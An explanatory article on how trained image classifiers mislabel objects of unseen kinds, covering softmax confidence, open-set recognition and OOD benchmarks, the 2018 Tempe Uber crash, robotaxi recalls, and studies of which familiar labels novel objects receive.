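# How trained classifiers label objects of kinds they have never seen, and what tests before deployment can reveal

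## What does a classifier do with an object of a kind it was never taught?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. To build one, engineers collect pictures, attach the right label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's labels match theirs. The categories on the list, which all have training examples, are the known classes. Novel categories are kinds of object that have no label on the list and no labelled examples in training.

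An ordinary classifier gives an object of an unfamiliar kind one of the labels it was trained on. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a diagnostic tool for five skin conditions that labels a sixth condition as one of the five. Such errors matter more in a fast-moving vehicle. The self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had kept changing its label for the woman in its path. Foreseeing these errors means answering three questions. Which label will the object get? How confident will the classifier be in that label? Will anything in the network's internal numbers mark the object as new? The answer to one question may not settle the others, as a toy example shows.

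### From picture to label

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each pixel. Successive layers turn the grid into features, which are properties of the picture that the network has learned to measure, each held as a number. In a network for photographs nobody picks the features, and many of them have no everyday name. The last layer computes a raw score, or logit, for every known class: it multiplies each feature by a weight that belongs to the class, then adds up the products and a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits are o₁, o₂ and so on up to o_q, the probability of class j is

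exp(o_j) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(o_q)).

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which a picture has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The probabilities are then 21%, 69% and 10%, so the classifier labels the picture "chicken" with 69% confidence.

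The probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows, so the full 100% is divided among the listed classes, with nothing left for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits in the chicken example would leave every probability unchanged. Confidence therefore measures how far the top class's logit is above the others, not how well that class fits the picture. The textbook states the underlying assumption that each example belongs to exactly one class on the list, which is true of the training pictures but not of a novel object.

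### Squares and circles

Suppose a classifier has two labels, "square" and "circle", and measures two features: c, the number of sharp corners, and r, the fraction of the outline that is curved. Suppose training has settled on these logits:

square = c
circle = 4r

A true square has four corners and no curves, so its logits are 4 and 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "square" is 54.6/55.6, or 98.2%. A true circle has logits 0 and 4, so the probability of "circle" is also 98.2%. The classifier makes no mistakes on the two classes it learned. The other five shapes in the table are novel.

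| Shape | c | r | Logits (square, circle) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (known) | 4 | 0 | 4, 0 | "square", 98.2% |
| Circle (known) | 0 | 1 | 0, 4 | "circle", 98.2% |
| Triangle | 3 | 0 | 3, 0 | "square", 95.3% |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0 | 6, 0 | "square", 99.8% |
| Half-disc | 2 | 0.61 | 2, 2.44 | "circle", 60.9% |
| Ellipse | 0 | 1 | 0, 4 | "circle", 98.2% |
| Flower outline made of eight arcs | 8 | 1 | 8, 4 | "square", 98.2% |

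The hexagon gets a higher confidence than the square itself. Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic: corners count as evidence for "square", and a hexagon has more of them. The training pictures contained shapes with four corners and shapes with none, so they never settled what should happen at six, and the weights simply carry the straight line onward. (Other rules would fit the same squares and circles just as well and treat the hexagon differently.)

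The classifier fails differently on the ellipse. The ellipse's two features are identical to a circle's, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two shapes. The flower outline's logits, 8 and 4, do differ from those in training, where one logit was always 4 and the other 0. But softmax uses only the difference between the logits, which is 4 for both the flower and a square, so the flower's top label gets the same 98.2% as a square's.

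### Closed sets and open sets

If we plot every possible shape by c and r, the line c = 4r divides the chart in two, and the classifier labels every point on one side "square". That side extends without limit, so shapes with twenty or a thousand corners are also labeled "square", with confidence rising as the corners increase, although all the training squares sit at a single point. Adding more labels creates more regions, but together they still cover the whole space.

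*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave this problem its first formal treatment. It used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that in its simplest form separates classes with a flat boundary. In the paper's example, a classifier trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon a dog, because the raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary and nothing limits how far that side extends. The paper calls a test "closed set" if all its classes appeared in training and "open set" if unknown classes can appear. Open-set recognition means giving each input either a known label or the label "unknown".

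Their formalization adds a cost that ordinary training leaves out, the open space risk. Of all the space that gets a given label, it is the share that lies far from any training example. For "square" in the toy classifier that share is close to the whole. A good open-set recognizer has to keep this risk low and its errors on the training data low at the same time. Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

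openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are the ones the system must identify. Testing the toy classifier on squares and circles alone gives an openness of 0. Adding the five novel shapes gives 1 − √(4/9), or 33%, and a test with a hundred kinds of shape gives 80%. The formula counts kinds and ignores resemblance, so a hundred polygons score the same as a hundred shapes of every description.

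In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) extended the argument to deep networks and attributed much of the problem to the softmax layer, whose probabilities must sum to one over the known classes. They used a network with a thousand labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish from outside its list "hammerhead shark". Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class, so requiring a minimum confidence would catch few of them. The toy classifier has the same problem. A 97% cutoff rejects the triangle and the half-disc but accepts the hexagon, the ellipse and the flower, and any cutoff high enough to reject the hexagon would also reject every real square.

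Another obvious repair is to add an "other" label and train the classifier to apply it to an assortment of objects. This works for unwanted objects that engineers can name and collect, but Bendale and Boult object that nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown. If the only training examples for "other" are triangles, it is still unclear how the classifier will label the hexagon.

### Other ways for a picture to be unfamiliar

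Researchers call an input out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not it belongs to a new category. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to new categories. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, but their correct labels are still among those the classifier was taught. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a driving system that has learned to recognize cars by day. Encountering a bicycle would be a semantic shift, while seeing a car at night would be a covariate shift. They treat the two shifts as independent because some attributes of an object determine its category and others can vary without changing it. A square, for example, must have four corners but can be drawn in any colour.

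Formal definitions of semantic shift do not quite agree. Wang and colleagues at one point define a pure semantic shift as a change in the labels that go with given pictures while the overall mix of pictures stays the same. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues note that a change in the labels also changes the pictures. Their version seems to fit novel objects better, since a hexagon is a new picture as well as a new category.

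Novelty also comes in degrees. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that gathers standard test sets, defines near novelty as semantic shift alone and far novelty as semantic shift plus an obvious change of style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ten categories of small photographs such as airplanes, birds and trucks, near novelty means photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles. Far novelty means handwritten digits, surface textures or whole scenes. The definition is hard to apply to ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that it is unclear what counts as near to them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so near novelty is harder to detect on that benchmark by definition.

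Corrupted pictures are the clearest case of covariate shift. ImageNet-C, one of the test sets used in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, each at five levels of severity. A classifier should treat a corrupted picture differently from a novel object because, as Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog. Low confidence does not separate the two cases. For example, a square with two corners worn round, so that c = 2 and a tenth of the outline is curved, has logits of 2 and 0.4. The toy classifier correctly labels it "square" at 83%, with far less confidence than it gives the hexagon.

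Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag corrupted pictures of known classes. Wang and colleagues include ImageNet-C among the shifts to detect, while the fuller of the two settings in Zhang and colleagues counts such pictures as known. Flagging a blurred picture of a dog is therefore a success on one test and a false alarm on the other. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the standard task is the same yes-or-no problem whether the unfamiliar inputs come from a new class, a corruption or a new domain. A good score for "OOD detection" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these the test contained.

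Some images are built deliberately to fool a model. The search in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) started from random pictures, altered them repeatedly, and kept the alterations that raised a network's confidence in some label. Within 50 rounds, a digit classifier was giving at least 99.99% confidence to pictures that look like static to a person. In a version of the search that favoured regular patterns, images for "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and an ImageNet network labelled red stitching on a white background as a baseball. The search had found features that separate a class from the others and had left out the rest of the object. The hexagon exposes the same weakness, though nobody designed it to. Run on the toy classifier, the search would produce a scribble with as many corners as fit on the page.

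Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the digit network with an extra label for fooling images, but a new search found images that fooled the retrained network too, even after they had repeated the process many times. This result is discouraging for defence against an opponent who starts a new search after each retraining, but it is weak evidence about ordinary unfamiliar objects such as raccoons, which don't come from a search for images that fool the network.

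An adversarial image is made by changing the pixels of a familiar picture too slightly for a person to notice. Bendale and Boult show one of a hammerhead shark that a classifier labels "scuba diver". Unlike an object of an unseen kind, an adversarial image still has its correct label on the classifier's list, so Yang and colleagues class such images under covariate shift.

### Measuring the detection of new objects

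To answer "unknown", a system needs to compute a novelty score for each input and flag those that score above a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the confidence. At any threshold, the system can flag a known object or miss a novel one, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To judge the score separately from the threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of novel inputs flagged against the share of known inputs flagged, over all thresholds. The area equals the chance that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

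The toy classifier shows how much the AUROC depends on the tester's choice of novel objects. Here the novelty score is one minus the classifier's confidence, and the known inputs are squares and circles. If the novel shapes are all triangles, each scores higher than every square and circle, so the AUROC is 1. If they are all hexagons, the AUROC is 0. An equal mixture of triangles and hexagons gives 0.5, with no change to the classifier.

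AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare novel objects are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, caution that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose a detector flags 90% of novel objects and 5% of known ones. Given a thousand objects, one of them novel, it will raise about fifty false alarms and have a 90% chance of flagging the novel object.

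Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the confidence-based score as a baseline for others to beat. One of their tests shows that confidence can help detect a new kind of object even when the classifier is very confident in a wrong label. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it printed characters from a different collection. Its average confidence that these were digits was 92%, but the AUROC was still 0.85 because its confidence was usually even higher on real digits.

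## Have self-driving cars failed because of unfamiliar objects?

The best-documented failures of self-driving cars involve familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a road or a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards at an angle. Clear cases of a car mislabelling a wholly new kind of object are hard to find in the public record, perhaps partly because companies rarely publish the labels their software assigned. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, investigators published a second-by-second table of the labels, which shows how much harm a wrong label can do once other software acts on it.

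### How a driving system uses a label

A conventional driving system works in stages. Detection finds things in the sensor data that stand apart from the road and the background, and classification labels each one. Tracking links detections over time into a single object with a speed and a heading. Prediction then estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds, and planning sets a path and a speed that keep the car clear of it.

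A self-driving car uses an object's label to predict what it will do next, because position and speed alone are often not enough. A postbox and a person waiting at the kerb are both still, but only the person might step into the road. A wrong label can therefore lead to a wrong forecast even when the sensors have measured the object's position perfectly.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An experimental driving system installed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's behaviour from its recorded data.

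The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicyclist, or as "other" if it was unknown. It predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical for its label. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as standing still, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

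Whenever an object's label changed, the system also stopped using its past positions. The NTSB investigators' table of the last few seconds shows the effect:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
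| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane and on its path |

Radar detected her when the SUV was about 350 feet away, and the system kept track of something at her position until the crash. But each time the system changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no past and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the system used the typical goal for that label and predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. Until the last moments, it did not predict that she would cross the road, although her successive positions showed that she was crossing it.

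At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian, whom it took for a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that plan to work, and the system detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. Even without the delay, the system's limits would have prevented it from braking in time. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and increase braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching maximum braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. The system was also designed not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe.

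The last safeguard was a human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard no later than about 2.1 seconds before the impact, which was 3.5 seconds after the system first detected the pedestrian. At that moment the system still classified the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

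The changing labels explain why the system detected no danger until it was too late to avoid her. Its failure to brake after that was a planning problem, and an alert operator could have made up for both failures.

The system already had a "pedestrian" label, so what it met was an unfamiliar combination of a person, a bicycle and a stretch of road without a crosswalk, rather than a new kind of object. It is less certain which part of the combination caused the trouble. The NTSB investigators write in one passage that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and its design did not account for jaywalkers. Elsewhere they treat the missing label and the missing jaywalking goal as separate faults. The label "bicycle" suggests that the bicycle also confused the classifier, but the investigators did not test this.

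The situation was also fairly ordinary. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But it also labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her past positions would have saved her if the labels had stayed wrong.

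The Volvo's standard automatic emergency braking might have done better than Uber's experimental system. Uber had switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

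### What went wrong in the robotaxi recalls

Most of the later evidence comes from recalls. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must write a notice and file it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis the repair is usually a software update, which companies have often installed before they file. In five filings by Waymo and Zoox between 2024 and 2026, the field for the cause of the defect is either empty or marked "NR", for "not reported". Identifying which stage failed therefore takes some inference, and for three of the eight recalls below the public record doesn't contain enough information to do so.

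| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars mishandled | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | A pickup on tow at an angle | Motion prediction |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | A utility pole | Detected, but underrated as a hazard |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains and gates | Unsettled: detection or response |
| Zoox, 2025 | 270 | Another car | Motion prediction |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Planning |
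| Waymo, June 2026 | Over 3,800 | Closed construction zones | Unsettled |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | Heavy smoke | Probably detection |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Not stated | Closed freeway lanes and hand-directed junctions | Unsettled |

The crash most similar to the one in Tempe involved a towed pickup. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo blamed an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion and did not mention its label. The software may well have labelled it "vehicle", which would have been correct, but a towed vehicle follows the tow truck whichever way it faces. Both collisions were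 at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, but they show that cars running the same software can repeat a mistake within minutes.

Predicting such motion correctly requires knowing something about how the two vehicles are connected. A Zoox patent, filed in 2021 and listed by Justia, covers software that determines whether two detected objects are parts of one jointed object and then predicts how the whole will move.

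Prediction can also fail with familiar objects such as cars. In April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi travelling at over 40 mph in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car. According to *Amazon’s Zoox issued a robotaxi software recall after a crash*, the company updated 270 vehicles to correct an "inaccurately confident prediction". Since the other vehicle was an ordinary car, the crash is not evidence about unfamiliar objects.

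Waymo's collisions with chains and gates might be examples, but its recall filing is too vague to tell. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. A car may hit a chain because it fails to detect it or because it detects it but does not respond properly, so the collisions alone don't show which explanation applies.

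Waymo wrote that its update had greatly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. A year later it recalled over 3,800 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones and hit the barriers, gates or chains there, according to Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway*. The cars may have failed to detect the closure, as the headline implies, or they could equally have detected every barrier and failed to work out that the road was shut. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had paused service in several cities because of flooded roads, and one of its cars had been stranded in floodwater in Atlanta for close to an hour.

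In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen if the perception system gave a pole "a low damage score", the map showed no hard road edge in front of it, and nothing else nearby made the car keep its distance. Waymo did not define the score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. The system has to detect an object before it can score it, so the error was in judging how much harm hitting the pole would do. The report does not include any label the system gave the pole.

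In the school bus case, the fault was in planning rather than labelling, since the cars recognised the buses well enough to stop for them. Waymo cars stopped for buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out, as the law requires, but set off again too early. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way. The behaviour appeared after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. It led to 12 citations and no collisions.

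Smoke comes closest to something the software failed to notice at all. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox wrote that the software "may not detect and respond to" heavy smoke, a phrase that covers both detection and response. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026) is more specific and describes a possible failure to detect the smoke.

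Zoox's engineers had already considered smoke, however, since the company described its update as an improvement to an "existing capability" for handling it. The incident also fits a wider problem of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders. The head of the regulator had complained of a "clear pattern" of this about a week before the recall became public, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

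The newest recall concerns situations more than objects. On November 20, 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one of the incidents behind the ban, in which a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling road block. In a rolling road block, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back.

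A police car, flashing lights and lane markings are all familiar, and the software may have labelled each of them correctly, but it apparently could not interpret the combination. Hogan says he had never heard of a rolling road block when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind it anyway.

None of the eight recalls clearly records a wrong label, but recalls can omit such errors. They cover behaviour that a company or regulator has judged to be a safety defect, so they leave out cases where a car mislabels a strange object but passes it safely. When a collision does happen, the notices seldom record how the software labelled the object.

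### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car should avoid hitting a sofa on the road whether or not its classifier has a label for sofas, so engineers add a second kind of detection that picks out any solid object without needing to classify it.

*Zoox Non-ML and Hybrid-ML Perception Techniques*, an unofficial compilation that draws on the company's patents, describes a way to detect objects without identifying them. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The software marks out a corridor along the car's intended path and keeps only the laser returns inside it. It fits a curve to the ground using a side view of the returns' heights, then labels each return as ground or as part of an object. This step uses no neural network or list of categories, so it can't miss an object just because the object is of an unfamiliar kind.

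An unfamiliar object can still go undetected if it produces too few usable lidar returns. According to the compilation, the check becomes coarser when fewer of the lidar's channels receive usable returns from the corridor. A thin chain across a driveway probably produces far fewer returns than a sofa.

Another approach starts with the ordinary classifier. The software first assigns sensor returns to the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists it has recognised. It then scores the remaining returns by how strongly the car should avoid whatever produced them.

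Both methods work well for a solid object that stays still in the car's path, but less well for one that moves or might start to. Uber's system in Tempe already had a label for unknown objects, and applying it to the woman made the forecast worse because the system treated all unknown objects as stationary. A better system would measure an unknown object's speed and project its path, and Uber later moved toward this by keeping objects' past positions. This approach works for an object that is already moving steadily, as the woman was.

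Predicting an object's movement from its past motion doesn't work if the object has yet to move. Suppose a car is travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and an unidentified object stands three metres to the side of its path. If the object is a bin, the car can drive past at full speed. If it is a person who steps out at a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, they will be in the car's path in just over two seconds, in which time the car travels about 40 metres. Both objects have been standing still, so to tell whether it should slow down in advance, the car has to identify the object, or at least detect that it might be alive.

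A car also has to decide which obstacles matter. If it brakes for every plastic bag and puff of exhaust, it becomes a nuisance and may be hit from behind, but if it ignores objects that seem harmless, it may drive into a pole, as the Waymo car did in Phoenix. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was meant to address the same problem.

The right balance between missing obstacles and stopping needlessly depends on the vehicle. *Nuro Perception Stack*, another unofficial compilation, describes how the delivery company Nuro could tune its detectors to catch more unknown obstacles because its vehicles were slow and carried no passengers. A few needless stops caused Nuro little trouble, but passengers in a robotaxi would soon lose patience with them.

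Some hazards in the recalls are not solid obstacles. Smoke and floodwater have no firm surface to avoid, a closed lane may be empty, and a police officer's raised hand is dangerous only if the driver ignores it.

Amazon, which owns Zoox, has applied for a patent on a way for a car's AI to flag things on the road that it has never seen, according to TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026), a Taiwanese report from July whose title means "Amazon's new self-driving car patent". Amazon's cars may not use the method described in the application. As the Tempe crash showed, labelling an object "unknown" helps only if the prediction and planning software responds sensibly to that label.

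Other developers hope to depend less on fixed categories by building end-to-end models, in which one large network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Carlson, an interviewee in Tech Brew (2026), argues that such models make a car better able to reason through scenes it has never encountered. He also stresses simulation and synthetic data, because nobody can list all the strange things that might appear together at one junction. His argument is plausible for cases like the rolling road block, where every object was familiar and only the combination was new, but he offers no crash figures to support it. Such a network may also not label each object separately, which would leave investigators without the kind of record that explained the crash in Tempe.

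## Which familiar label does a novel object get?

Crash records rarely preserve the label that a car's software gave an object, but anyone with a trained image classifier can test it on photographs of things missing from its list and note the labels. The labels follow some pattern but aren't always sensible. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, give the example of an osteospermum, a garden flower that looks much like a daisy. A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes gave high logits to "daisy", a close relative, and also to "sea urchin", an animal. Both labels make some visual sense, since all three things are roundish with thin parts radiating from the middle. The network can give a label a high logit even if the object has nothing else in common with what the label describes.

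### Working back from the wrong labels

In *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) tried to use a classifier's wrong labels to work out what a novel object really was, which is possible only if those labels carry some information about it. Their method, ConSE, combines an ordinary classifier's labels with word vectors, without changing the classifier. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 500, that stands for a word. The team computed the vectors from 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

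ConSE has three steps:

1. The classifier computes probabilities for its thousand known labels, and ConSE keeps the ten largest, p₁ to p₁₀.
2. It averages the word vectors s₁ to s₁₀ of those ten labels, weighting each by its probability: f = (p₁s₁ + … + p₁₀s₁₀) / (p₁ + … + p₁₀).
3. It compares f with the word vectors of labels that the classifier never learned, and picks the one that points in the most similar direction.

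Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 60% probability of showing a lion and a 40% probability of showing a tiger. The average then lies between the two words, probably close to "liger", the name for a cross between the two animals.

Norouzi and colleagues tested ConSE on three sets of unseen ImageNet categories. They measured distance in steps along ImageNet's category tree, which runs from general to specific.

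| Unseen categories | Candidate labels | First guess correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two steps of a known class | 1,589 | 9.4% | 0.06% |
| Within three steps | 7,860 | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| All | 20,841 | 1.4% | 0.005% |

Accuracy for the nearest categories is about 150 times better than chance, so the known labels carry information about the unseen object. Adding more distant categories lowers accuracy, but it also increases the number of candidates, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from distance alone.

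The top label contains nearly all the information. When ConSE used only that label instead of the top ten, its first prediction was still right 9.3% of the time.

The paper's examples suggest why. The classifier's top three labels for a farm machine were "thresher", "tractor" and "harvester", all good descriptions. For a Steller sea lion they were "sea lion", "carpenter's plane" and "cowboy boot", and for a hamster "hamster", "broccoli" and "Pomeranian". The first label is right in a broad sense, and the next two are often absurd. Norouzi and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common each pattern is. The test was also easier in places than it sounds, because a Steller sea lion is a kind of sea lion, a label the classifier had already learned.

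A more direct measure uses the known labels that the classifier gives. For the nearest set of categories, an average of 18% of its top five labels were among those closest to the true label in the tree, compared with 7% for the full set. Both figures somewhat understate the classifier's performance, since the closest labels include unseen ones that it cannot give.

ConSE also depends on advance knowledge that the object is new. When Norouzi and colleagues included the thousand known labels as candidates alongside the nearest unseen ones, the share of correct first guesses dropped from 9.4% to 0.3%. This is unsurprising, because the average of a few known labels' vectors will usually lie close to one of those vectors.

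### One category, many labels

A classifier's errors on a novel category are harder to predict when the wrong labels vary from picture to picture. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, found that labels varied widely for pictures of rangoli, a South Asian art form that uses geometric and floral patterns, and for microscope images. They gave 100 pictures from each category to two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2.

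The most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures with ResNet-50 and 14% with MobileNetV2. For microscopy pictures, the shares were 15% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37% to 63% of the pictures, depending on the category and network, compared with 89% to 99% for photographs of cats, dogs and cars.

That comparison overstates the difference. Before counting, Ponde and colleagues merged the labels for breeds of cat and dog and types of car into broad groups, so a beagle and a poodle both counted as "dog". ImageNet has more than a hundred labels for dogs, and without the merging, the labels for a mixed set of dogs would have scattered too. The rangoli labels are also far from random. If a classifier picked labels for 100 pictures at random from a list of a thousand, few labels would come up twice, and the top five would cover only about ten pictures.

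To find out why the labels scatter, Ponde and colleagues looked at the features in the layer just before the logits, of which ResNet-50 has 2,048 and MobileNetV2 has 1,280. For each category they averaged every feature over 100 pictures, then divided by the total so that the numbers added up to one. They call the result the category's blueprint. It records which features are relatively strong for that category and ignores how strong they are overall. They scaled each single picture in the same way and measured how far it departs from the blueprint with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

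D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k)),

where P(k) is the picture's share for feature k and Q(k) is the blueprint's. Take a network with only two features and a blueprint of 0.5 and 0.5. A picture with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.02, and one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.37.

Pictures of cats, dogs and cars were close to the blueprints of their own categories, and the blueprints for cats and dogs were more alike than those for cats and cars. Pictures of rangoli and microscope images were much further from their own blueprints. Pictures whose features differ this much could be expected to get different labels.

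A large divergence does not prove that a category is new, though. Photographs of Turkish roads departed further from a blueprint of Indian roads than other Indian photographs did, although both sets show roads. (Sleeping and standing cats, by contrast, were almost indistinguishable.)

Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative, which seems right for a test of two image networks on 100 pictures per category. Their choice of novel categories is probably a bigger limitation. "Microscopy" is a way of taking pictures rather than a kind of object, and rangoli artists aim for variety. The networks may label pictures from a narrower category quite differently.

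### Lookalikes, backgrounds and default labels

The viceroy butterfly isn't among ImageNet's thousand standard classes, but the monarch is. The two species have evolved to look so alike that the easiest way to tell them apart is a black line across the viceroy's hindwing. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) studied 525 ImageNet classifiers, and every one labelled more than half of its viceroy pictures "monarch". So when a novel object closely resembles one of a classifier's classes, its label is fairly easy to predict.

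When a novel object doesn't closely resemble any known class, its label may depend on things other than the object. *DCAC* (2026) compared novel images that had received the same known label, some with high confidence and some with low. On average, the low-confidence images resembled the high-confidence ones more than they resembled real members of the class. The paper offers background as one explanation. If most training pictures of some bird show it on water, the network may learn to count water as evidence for the bird, and an unfamiliar boat would then get the bird's label. The network would make the same mistake with other boats on water.

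Some classes act as a default. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of tests on medical images, includes a classifier for surgical instruments. When it was given pictures of instruments from a different collection, their features mostly fell near those of one known class, "Grasper". The paper suggests that the classifier uses this label for instruments that don't clearly belong to another class. It also gave the label with more confidence on the new pictures than on familiar data, averaging 94% against 79%. The toy classifier's labeling of half the chart as "square" is a simple example of a default class.

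How widely a network spreads its labels for novel pictures seems to depend partly on how much the pictures vary. In *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026), a network trained to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 categories put every picture of pure noise into one of three classes, but spread photographs of unseen objects more evenly over the categories. Noise pictures look much the same, and the network's features for them formed a tight cluster. However, the training method uses noise pictures, so the noise was not really new to the network.

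### Do different networks give the same label?

In the monarch result, hundreds of networks made the same mistake, one that a person might well make too. Networks can also share much stranger mistakes. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) shows a photograph of a viceroy that 105 networks labelled "fox squirrel". A vote among several networks is therefore a poor safeguard, at least when all of them were trained on the same collection of photographs and may have picked up the same misleading cues.

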